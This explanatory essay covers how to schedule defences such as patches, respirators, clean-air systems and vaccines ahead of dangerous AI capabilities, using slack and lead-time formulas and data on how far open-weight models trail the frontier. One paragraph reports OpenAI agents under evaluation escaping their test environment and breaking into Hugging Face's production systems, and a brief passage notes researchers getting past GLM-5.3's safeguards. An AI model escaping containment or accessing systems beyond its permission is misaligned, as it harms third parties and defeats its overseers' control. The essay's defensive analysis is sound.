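# Timing Defensive Uses of AI Against the Arrival of Dangerous AI Capabilities

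## What it means to schedule defences against AI capabilities

AI can help people break into computers, make pathogens and deceive one another, and it can also help people guard against each of these. Scheduling defences against AI capabilities means estimating when AI systems will be able to do a particular dangerous thing and how long the protection against it takes to build and install, then starting early enough that the protection comes first. Philosophers and technologists were debating the underlying question, whether anyone can influence the order in which technologies arrive, well before the current generation of AI.

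Both defenders and attackers can use an AI system that finds flaws in software. If the maintainers of a hospital records system run it first, they can repair the flaws and send out an update, and a criminal who runs the same AI a year later will find much less to use. If the criminal runs it first, the maintainers learn about the flaws from the break-ins. The two cases differ only in who runs the AI first. If both started at the same time, the criminal would still have the advantage, because he needs only one working flaw and can use it the same day, while the repair has to reach every hospital.

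### The vocabulary of a schedule

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that would let the system or its user cause severe harm. A defence is any tool, institution or physical measure that prevents, detects or limits such harm. This includes measures that don't involve AI, such as air filters or a rule that makes sellers of DNA check their orders. The deadline is the date by which a defence must be working to be useful against a given capability. The lead time is the time from the start of work on a defence until it is widely used, including both invention and installation. Slack is the time left before the deadline, minus the lead time.

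Suppose, for illustration, that criminals will have the flaw-finding AI in 18 months, and that writing, testing and installing the repairs in a country's hospitals takes 24 months. Slack is 18 − 24 = −6 months, so the defence will be six months late even if work starts today, unless someone shortens the work or delays the criminals' access.

Access to an AI capability depends a good deal on the kind of model. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a company that keeps such a model on its own computers can choose its users and cut them off. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so nobody can withdraw it after release. Dangerous capabilities therefore tend to appear first with a few developers and spread later. This delay gives defenders some of what the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer.

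The offence-defence balance, a term from military strategy, describes whether an advance helps attackers or defenders more. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, applied it to AI by asking how releasing a model affects society as a whole, whereas the older literature compared two rival states. They regard most advanced models as usable for both attack and defence, and they allow that one model may favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. They also expect attackers to have a natural advantage, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less planning and coordination than protecting everything. Much of that advantage is a difference in lead time, since defenders who get a model at the same time as attackers will take longer to be ready.

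### From differential development to defensive acceleration

People have long wanted to develop protective technology ahead of destructive technology. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg finds a possible first case in the school of Mo Zi, in China's Warring States era. To make aggressive war impractical, its members tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught besieged cities how to hold out.

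The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the strategy its modern name, differential technological development, in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He argued that a ban probably can't stop a technology with large commercial potential, and that with some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, the technologies to speed up included vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors.

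Bostrom's other example was advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble objects atom by atom and might copy themselves out of control. In his view, defensive systems should be in place before many independent powers could obtain offensive ones, since a secret that many people share is extremely hard to contain. This is already a deadline, set by the spread of the technology, which may come some time after its invention.

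For about twenty years the idea circulated mostly among people who worried about catastrophic risks. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, put it into the language of innovation policy, with climate change as their precedent: the advance of low-emission technology shows that the relative timing of technologies can limit a harm. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues sorted technologies into four categories. Risk-increasing technologies cause harm or could cause a catastrophe. The other three all reduce risk, by different routes:

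- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Sandberg's examples include the electronic locks that the United States began putting on its nuclear weapons in the 1960s.
- Defensive technologies leave the risky technology as it is and reduce the damage, as seat belts and airbags do for cars.
- Substitute technologies deliver the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy does in place of fossil fuels.

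*Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), a peer-reviewed version of the paper, renamed the approach but kept its two practical conditions. Someone must anticipate or identify what a technology will do, and someone must be able to change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are sometimes possible, which is a modest claim, and probably rightly so.

People have sometimes failed to meet the first condition, anticipating the danger. Sandberg recalls the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told Ufimtsev that the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers found it and used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks anticipation is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, when improvement comes in small steps, or when the technology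 spreads slowly. Encryption is the clearest example of success. Engineers know that a powerful quantum computer would break nearly all current encryption, and replacement codes are already on the way, though nobody has yet built a computer that can do this.

In late 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the idea a political side under the name d/acc, usually read as defensive accelerationism, though the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. Buterin wanted faster progress in physical, biological, cyber and informational protection, in forms that do not give more power to a central authority. The follow-up essay *d/acc* (2025) argues that free and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy, and that where attack is easy, people look for a protector who may then keep power permanently.

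The same essay takes up the criticism that Buterin found most compelling. AI safety researchers told Buterin that the world could build all these defences if it had 50 years, but that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, might be three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. On that timeline, most of the defences on the list have negative slack. Buterin largely accepted the point. The essay backs legal liability for AI harms and, if that proves too weak, a standing ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Such a delay would add slack, and Buterin argues that it would be worthwhile because a year of wartime effort can achieve what a complacent world would take a century to do.

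### When AI can build the defences

Early writing on differential development assumed that people would do the protective work, though Bostrom (2002) foresaw an exception. He argued that superintelligence would speed up progress in nanotechnology so much that it would shorten the dangerous period between the first self-copying machines and an adequate defence against them, and that this was a reason to want superintelligence early. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, objected that this is not at all obvious, because superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

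As of December 2026, the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work in large teams. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. The best open-weight models are some months behind. AI labour, meaning work done by AI systems that people would otherwise have to do, is now available to anyone building a defence or planning an attack.

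AI progress now affects both the deadline for a defence and the date it can be ready, which planners could once treat separately. Better models bring the deadline closer, but they also shorten the research, writing and programming needed to build the defence. They do much less to shorten clinical trials, factory construction or installation.

It also makes a narrower kind of intervention possible, which is to speed up particular protective uses of AI models without changing the models themselves. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes this as a form of differential development. Forethought concedes that most such gains will not last. The market may catch up within a year or two, and later models may make the early work trivial to repeat. A short-lived gain can still be worth funding if it comes at a crucial time. Getting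 a tool a year sooner is worth a great deal if the deadline falls within that year, but perhaps very little if it falls five years later. A funder needs some estimate of the dates to tell these cases apart.

### Does anyone choose the order?

The main objection to scheduling defences is that people cannot control when a technology arrives. Its best-known formulation is Bostrom's own technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. On this view, a capability that funders neglect will still arrive, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom also listed ways in which the conjecture could be false.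 A capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop with any amount of effort, or people might be able to develop it but never do so.

Sandberg's survey of past bans offers some evidence for the objection. None of the bans was completely effective, but they worked best where the technology needed large, expensive and visible facilities, where few people wanted it, or where one body could decide and enforce. They tended to fail under the opposite conditions. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but the American attempt to contain strong encryption in the 1990s largely failed because code is easy to copy. A downloadable AI model is also easy to copy, so it seems much closer to encryption than to a uranium plant.

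When any one developer can release a technology to everybody, a harmful release becomes more likely as the number of developers grows, because only one has to misjudge the risk. If each of 20 independent developers has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that release is safe, the chance that at least one releases the technology is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 50 developers, it is about 92%. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas named this the unilateralist's curse.

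The reply is that the conjecture is about which capabilities people will eventually have and leaves their order open. Bostrom made this point when he presented the conjecture, noting that research funding can bring some capabilities sooner and that the results of having them all may depend on the order in which they arrived. Sandberg gives the historical example of vaccines, which could have come before long-range sea voyages. If they had, the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas need not have happened. The unilateralist's curse also helps defenders, since a protective project needs only one willing funder, however many others turn it down.

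This answers the conjecture, but it is unclear whether anyone can change the order in which technologies arrive by enough to matter. Sandberg notes that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought their technologies forward by a decade or more, but each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a more encouraging example. Decades of support helped make it cheaper, with the price of a panel falling by about 20% each time total shipments doubled. Sandberg also warns that the approach suits general-purpose technologies badly because their effects are hard to predict, and AI is about as general as a technology can be. A single new model may make both the attack and the defence possible on the same day. The remaining choices would then be who gets the model first and what they prepare beforehand.

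Scheduling defences makes sense even if a fairly strong version of the conjecture is true, because planners don't need to delay the dangerous capability to have a defence ready when it arrives. If the capability is bound to arrive, planners face a real deadline and have more reason to start early.

Nielsen raises another difficulty: people disagree about which technologies are defensive. A missile shield protects the country that owns it, but may also tempt that country to strike first. Even a vaccine can serve an attacker who withholds it from others. Scheduling narrows the disagreement, because it is easier to settle whether a given measure would blunt a given capability by a given date than whether a whole field of technology is good for the world. The missile shield would still be a hard case. Nielsen also admits to being tempted by a just-in-time approach, in which society responds to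 problems once they are imminent or well understood. That may be sensible for a defence with a short lead time, but it fails when the defence takes longer to build than the warning lasts.

### What a planner has to estimate

For each pairing of a capability with a defence, a planner needs to know the deadline, the lead time and the benefit, meaning how much harm the defence would prevent. Delay reduces the benefit more for some threats than for others. Sandbrink and colleagues think differential development can still be useful late in the spread of some harmful technologies, and software patches released after the first attacks still protect hospitals that haven't been attacked yet. But a defence that came a week late might be useless against Bostrom's self-copying machines.

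None of these quantities is known precisely, and single best guesses can mislead. Suppose the deadline is between 12 and 36 months away and the lead time is between 12 and 30 months. The midpoints, 24 and 21, give three months of slack, but the full range runs from 18 months late to 24 months early. Much depends on whether the deadline and the lead time shorten together. If fast AI progress shortens both to 12 months, the defence arrives just in time. But if installation alone takes 24 months however good the models are, the same progress leaves the defence at least a year late.

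## How a dangerous capability becomes a deadline

The deadline for a defence depends on how fast the dangerous capability spreads. Usually somebody foresees the capability, a developer demonstrates it in a laboratory, and then a product that has it goes on sale. Other developers then copy it more cheaply or publish a model with open weights. Finally, someone able and willing to do harm uses it, and a defence against misuse has to be working before then.

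AI hacking went through all of this in less than a year. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks. A few months later, closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, began to solve some of them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build a complete exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic expected other developers to catch up, so it gave the model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

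Copies soon followed. In June the Chinese company Z.ai published an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. Researchers at Graphistry who evaluated it suggested that Z.ai might have trained it on the output of two American models, which is called distillation. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In August Z.ai offered the next version, GLM-5.3, only to selected security partners, but it was openly available by late September. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for a competitor, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

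In mid-August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers at the firm Dream had found attackers already using open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

The last stage can take much longer in other fields. A hacker with a capable model already has most of what an attack needs. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a would-be bioterrorist still has to obtain materials and equipment and learn practical laboratory skills. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, Qi Haotian adds that AI design tools are most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak and materials cross borders easily. Since pathogens also cross borders, the country with the weakest controls may set the deadline for everyone. The date when a capability becomes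 widely available is therefore a cautious estimate of the deadline, probably about right for hacking and perhaps somewhat early for pathogens.

Defences can act at different points. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the final stage into the harmful use, the initial harm and the wider impact. Its example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails to a company's staff. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, train people to recognise the emails, or put false documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less. If one of these measures won't be ready in time, another may be.

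### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner defines the adaptation buffer as the time lag between frontier models and widely available ones. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare. The buffer opens when someone can clearly forecast a dangerous capability or a frontier model first shows it, and closes when the capability becomes widely available. Toner thought the buffer had already opened for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do this.

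Developers can lengthen the buffer by testing earlier and more carefully for particular dangers, so that it starts sooner, or by delaying the release of openly available equivalents, so that it ends later.

The window for preparing defenses eventually closes because a given level of AI performance keeps getting cheaper to reach. Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target: the frontier, meaning whichever models are most capable at the time, and a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, in whatever model it appears. Training the best model costs more each year, so regulators concerned with the frontier need to watch only a few very large computing clusters. But once one model has a certain capability, better training methods and chips let other developers reproduce it for less.

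In 2020, the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Bernardi and colleagues note that two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training methods become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that costs $60 million to train today would cost $10 million in a year and under $2 million in two, even if chips did not improve. Models also get cheaper to run. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

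### How long the buffer is now

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. Attacking one of these networks takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models on both kinds of test. Lee and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, place GLM-5.3 on a version of Epoch AI's capability index that measures hacking ability.

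For AI in general, Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date when the best model in the world was not significantly better. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

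| Measurement | Open-weight models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, internal tests | released January–September 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | just under 7 |
| Lee and Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI, general | best available, January 2023–October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, general | best available, January–May 2026 | 4 (6 on a stricter test) |
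| *How far behind are open models*, public tests | best available | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | best available | 8–10 |

The shorter figures probably understate the gap, because developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more heavily for public tests and closed developers sometimes withhold their strongest models. AISI also warns that its results cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. For hacking, six months is a reasonable working estimate of the gap as of late 2026, give or take a few months.

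An average score can also hide an occasional complete success, which is what an attacker cares about. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts the model well behind the frontier. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but in one of its ten attempts it completed the whole attack. The simulated network had no active defenders. Still, an attacker can try repeatedly at little cost. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long run cost about $85 on the closed models it used for comparison and $46 on GLM-5.2.

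A model with open weights may still be too big to run on a home computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, though the real lag may be somewhat longer because developers often tune small models for particular tests. Kimi K3 is much too big for such a card. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, and the card has 32 gigabytes of memory. Anyone who wants to run Kimi K3 has to own or rent much more powerful hardware, and a rental company might notice what the customer is doing. That safeguard disappears once a smaller model can do the same job on a home computer.

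### Working out the slack

With the date of wide availability in place of the deadline, the formula for slack becomes:

slack = date of wide availability − today − lead time

Suppose the managers of a hospital network hear about Mythos Preview in April 2026 and need nine months to repair their software. They want to finish before criminals can download a comparable model. If they use AISI's 2025 estimate of a 6 to 10 month lag, they will expect that model between October 2026 and February 2027. Their slack is then between −3 months (6 − 9) and +1 month (10 − 9).

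GLM-5.3 was available by September, five months after the announcement. The hospitals need nine months to finish, so the slack was 5 − 9 = −4 months. They will finish in January 2027, after four months of exposure. If the managers had acted on a forecast in October 2025, they would have had 11 months and finished two months before the model was available.

The date depends on which fixed capability the managers fear. If they fear any downloadable model that can build exploits unaided, the date is September 2026. If they fear a downloadable model as strong as Mythos Preview in every respect, it may be later. Lee and Barry put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from its August launch gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

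### Restrict, delay or adapt

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for nonproliferation, modelled on the controls that keep uranium and chemical-weapon ingredients away from terrorists. Governments would license and track advanced AI chips, and the chips could report their location and switch themselves off if smuggled. Developers would protect their models' weights from terrorists and rogue employees, though the paper considers it implausible that they could keep out a superpower's spies. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests and check the identity of researchers who need fuller access. Governments would agree to ban the release of weights for any model as capable as an expert virologist.

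Their main reason is that some defences will not be ready in time. Treatments for an engineered pathogen take longer to develop than the pathogen takes to spread, and many viruses still have no cure. Power and water systems run software that can go unrepaired for years or decades, because operators can't interrupt service or the software's maker has gone out of business. A six-month buffer makes almost no difference when a defence takes ten years to prepare. Hendrycks and colleagues would let technologies that favour defenders spread freely, and would restrict those that favour attackers when the possible harm is catastrophic.

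Toner agrees about the danger but thinks indefinite restriction would be ineffective and oppressive. Toner imagines a world where building a bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching everyone with a large enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. Restrictions on a fixed AI capability would have to widen in the same way. Export controls can limit who builds the largest computing clusters, but they cannot stop someone from running eight chips in a basement.

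Toner therefore favours a limited delay, like the one that already exists when developers keep frontier models private, and large, urgent projects to use the time. These could include helping infrastructure operators rework their security, screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and planning how to recover from a major cyberattack.

The proposed ban on publishing dangerous weights suggests a partial answer to Toner. Terrorists can get models like GLM-5.3 without training them because a few well-funded companies publish the weights. If all of those companies stopped, such models would not become widely available until small groups could afford to train them or somebody stole one, which might add years to the buffer. Without an agreement, though, any one company could end the buffer for everyone by publishing, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Hendrycks and colleagues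 expect China to see its own interest in controls, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they cooperated on nuclear, chemical and biological arms.

Kapoor and Narayanan would put the money into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They think restriction gains a few months at most, and the measurements largely support them. They argue that for a longer delay, governments would have to license new models, restrict open weights, and increasingly control what people may publish and research. They also call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that makes training cheaper could undo it, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared.

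One cited precedent is automated tools for finding software flaws, which surpassed human experts years ago. Anyone, including attackers, could download these tools, and they became a core part of defence.

That precedent is stronger for web browsers than for power stations. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that frequently updated software such as Chrome can be fairly resilient, but they worry about equipment that nobody updates. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic, Papadatos, similarly argues that hospitals cannot adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

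Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and they accept that restricting access might help in the short run. They admit that resilience requires many agencies to work together, which the US government does badly. But they argue that the dangerous models will spread anyway, so governments need to get better at ordinary policymaking. However, slow government lengthens the lead time of nearly every measure they recommend.

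The value of a few months of restriction depends on how long the defence takes. They could be decisive for a software repair that takes half a year, but would hardly matter for a programme that takes five years. Toner's position here is the most persuasive of the three and is close to Kapoor and Narayanan's. Toner also suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, and worry at least as much about AI taking control as about terrorists.

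Toner acknowledges that buffers can fail. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic upheaval and international crises. Even a single threat might leave too little time, or infrastructure operators might find the necessary changes too hard. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave defenders with no buffer.

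### Harm before release

There is also no buffer when a developer's own systems do the harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes how the agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their test environment and entered Hugging Face's production systems. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself. Neither a ban on open weights nor a later release of OpenAI's model would have prevented the break-in, because no outsider had to obtain the model.

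Toner leaves the risk of AI systems escaping human control out of the argument about buffers, and is much less confident that adaptation would work against it. For defences against this risk, the deadline in the formula should be the day the developer first runs the model with the means to act on other computers, not the date of wide availability. Hendrycks and colleagues propose continuously monitoring AI systems that do AI research and isolating them from outside networks. A developer needs both measures working before that first run, which may happen months before release and without the knowledge of a company in Hugging Face's position.

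## How long a defence takes, and which parts AI cannot speed up

Because AI shortens some parts of the lead time much more than others, a planner has to estimate the parts separately.

A defence goes through seven stages before it is widely used. Researchers find out what works, and engineers turn it into something a factory can make. Testers check that it is safe and effective, regulators approve it, and manufacturers produce it. Then somebody installs or distributes it, and people adopt it, which includes using it properly.

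AI labour helps most with research and engineering. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought expect AI to speed up fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as computational biology, more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. The later stages include some thinking work, such as planning trials and writing applications, but they mostly consist of waiting for patients, machines, deliveries and officials. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* lists laboratories, manufacturing capacity and public-health institutions among the things biodefence needs besides technology.

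### The lead-time formula

A simple formula separates the two kinds of work:

T = C/s + P

The lead time is T = C/s + P, where C is the time the thinking work would take people without AI, s is the number of times faster AI makes that work, and P is the time taken by the remaining physical and institutional steps. The relation is the same as Amdahl's law in computer science, which limits how much extra processors can speed up a program when part of it has to run in sequence.

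If C is 24 months and P is 12, the defence takes 36 months without AI. A tenfold speed-up reduces that to 24/10 + 12 = 14.4 months, and even an unlimited speed-up would leave 12. Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold speed-up saves only about two months, so taking three months off the factory's schedule would save more.

Attackers have AI too. Imagine an attack that needs 30 months of thinking work and 2 months of physical work, with both sides starting today and using the same AI:

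| AI speed-up | Attack ready (months) | Defence ready (months) | Slack (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 36 | −4 |
| 2 times | 17 | 24 | −7 |
| 10 times | 5 | 14.4 | −9.4 |
| 100 times | 2.3 | 12.2 | −9.9 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 12 | −10 |

Faster AI helps both sides here, but it makes the defence later relative to the attack. In general,

slack = (C of attack − C of defence)/s + (P of attack − P of defence)

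As s grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and only the difference in physical work remains. A pathogen attack involves some physical work, but the attacker has to equip only one laboratory, while defenders may have to equip tens of millions of people.

In the formula, the stages run one after another and P is fixed. Real programmes can overlap stages, and a good choice of design can reduce P.

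### Respirators

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), begins his pandemic defence plan, *The Four Pillars*, with an old technology, elastomeric respirators. These are reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters. He starts there because any pathogen has to enter the body, and the lungs are the hardest entrance to protect. Preparing a treatment for every pathogen on a list, by contrast, fails against an attacker who picks one that isn't on it.

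These masks typically cost $20 to $80, keep out at least 99% of particles and work for six months on one set of filters. If everybody's mask also filtered the air they breathe out, only 1% of 1% of the particles would pass between people, a 10,000-fold reduction. The plan puts the masks' storage life at more than ten years, and Snyder-Beattie told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it is 20 years.

The United States has mostly relied on disposable N95 masks. In *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, the Federation of American Scientists compares the roughly 540 million N95s in the national stockpile in 2022 with about 50 million essential workers. If each worker used one a day, the masks would run out in less than 11 days. A $20.1 million contract listed by ASPR, the federal agency responsible for the stockpile, lets the manufacturer Moldex make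 38 million more, which is less than one day's supply. Protecting those workers for six months would take about 9 billion disposable masks or 50 million reusable elastomeric ones.

Governments have been slow to switch from disposable masks to reusable respirators. The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) recommended a first purchase of 200,000 reusable respirators for about $10 million, or $50 each. A year later, the center's *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk During Emergencies* (2025) was still arguing for including them in the stockpile. In June 2026 the US military's Defense Health Agency asked suppliers about storing masks for a pandemic, and its *Market Research for Vendor-Managed Inventory of Pandemic PPE and Medical Supplies* (2026) specifies up to 9 million N95s.

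Snyder-Beattie's target is much larger. It calls for 30 million elastomeric respirators for American critical workers by the end of 2027, for less than $500 million. That is under $17 each, which is below the plan's own price range. At $50 each, they would cost $1.5 billion. According to the plan, a dedicated effort should lower the price substantially, and some overseas manufacturers already say they can make a mask for under $5. As of December 2026 about 13 months remain, so factories would have to deliver more than 2 million masks a month. The target looks technically feasible, but procuring the masks on that budget and schedule looks doubtful.

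Since the design already exists, C is close to zero and nearly all of the lead time is P. After purchasing, the slowest step may be getting the right mask to each worker. The plan's goal is for most critical workers to have one within 24 hours of an emergency, so the masks have to be stored near them. Tight-fitting masks also have to seal against the face. CDC's *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile* stresses that buyers need to know which models their employees were fit tested for. Stored masks also need checking. Occupational Health & Safety's *New NIOSH Bulletin Explains How to Sample and Test Stockpiled Respirators* (2026) describes a procedure that starts with drawing 40 masks at random from each production lot and running three laboratory tests.

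Governments can shorten some of this without AI by changing the rules. Occupational Health & Safety's *Respiratory Protection* (2026) reports a US proposal to drop the medical evaluation that workers need before using an N95 or a loose-fitting powered respirator. The FDA (2026) issued draft guidance in April on its compliance policy for respirators, including elastomeric ones.

### Clean indoor air

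People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep, so they also need rooms with safe air. Filters remove pathogens from the air that passes through them. Far-UVC is short-wavelength ultraviolet light that damages microbes but penetrates skin and eyes much less than conventional germicidal ultraviolet, so lamps can shine directly into an occupied room.

Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*, by a member of staff at the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity, describes a 2022 laboratory experiment in which far-UVC cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98.4% while staying within exposure limits. That was equivalent to changing the air 184 times an hour. The CDC recommends at least 5 air changes an hour for workplaces, and American operating rooms need 20. The 98.4% and 184 figures are consistent if ordinary ventilation was changing the air about three times an hour, because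 the bacteria left would then be 3/(3 + 184), or 1.6%, of the previous level.

Cleaner air may not reduce infections proportionally, because people also infect one another at close range and in rooms without ultraviolet lamps. *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?* estimates that germicidal ultraviolet of all kinds can cut airborne spread by 30 to 75%, though how well it works outside the laboratory is uncertain. The largest real-world trial of portable air filters, led by University of Bristol researchers, found no reduction in respiratory infections in care homes, according to AirQualityNews' *Air filters fail to reduce infections in care homes, trial finds*. The headline of CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* adds that they help only if people use them properly. If so, planners have to allow time for people to start using the filters properly, as well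 as time to install them.

For far-UVC, the slowest step is probably safety testing. Görlitz, Justen and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the safety of new germicidal far-UVC technologies*, call for high-dose, long-term exposure trials and for measurements of how biological effects vary with wavelength. AI could help to design those trials and analyse the results, but it cannot shorten the years of exposure. *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?* says the light is likely to be safe but calls for more research on eyes, vulnerable groups, and the ozone and other indoor pollution that the lamps can create. It also warns of a public backlash if lamps are installed before there is enough confidence in their safety.

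Cost is another obstacle. Far-UVC is getting cheaper but still costs more than conventional ultraviolet. One commenter on *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration* estimated that a cheap lamp would cost about nine months of Nigeria's minimum wage and a high-quality one 46 months. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that the technology is far from worldwide use.

Blueprint Biosecurity has published a 266-page report on far-UVC. According to *Exploring Far-UVC*, the organisation is asking for comments on its plan and hiring a director for a programme on airborne infection. Conventional ultraviolet, shone across the upper part of a room above people's heads, dates from the 1930s and avoids some of the safety questions, but hospitals are still piloting it. In October 2026 the Canadian infection-control coalition CHAIR announced facility-wide trials in two provinces in *Canadian Hospitals Prepare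 to Test the Final Step in Engineered Infection Prevention* (2026). Its agreements with the hospitals were letters of intent.

Snyder-Beattie's plan includes a faster, improvised option for emergencies. Glycol vapour, used in theatre fog machines, appears to kill pathogens in air and on surfaces. The United States makes enough triethylene glycol each year to treat all its industrial floor space continuously and some of its housing. Household insulation might serve as filter material. The goal is a guidebook or AI assistant that would let a randomly chosen group of people convert a building within two weeks, cutting pathogens from the environment 1,000- to 100,000-fold. If this is possible at all, Snyder-Beattie expects it by the end of 2027, for perhaps $5 million to $10 million a year.

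AI could speed up this project more than most others because much of the work is finding and explaining methods that use existing materials, but the methods still need testing in real rooms. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* suggests projects as basic as making an effective air filter from household textiles and finding a home-made way to measure whether the number of microbes in a room has fallen.

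### Vaccines and Operation Warp Speed

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best-known case of shortening a long lead time. Scientists in China published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna and its government partners settled the design of their vaccine two days later. The United States authorised it on 18 December.

| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
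|---|---|---|
| Design | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making and checking the first doses | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
| Early trials and preparation for the large trial | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the application | 27 July–30 November | 126 |
| Regulator's review | 30 November–18 December | 18 |

Design took 2 of the 342 days to authorisation, so an AI that could design the vaccine instantly would have shortened that time by less than 1%. Researchers had also spent years learning how to build such vaccines and studying related viruses, which the 2-day figure leaves out, but they had done most of that work by January 2020.

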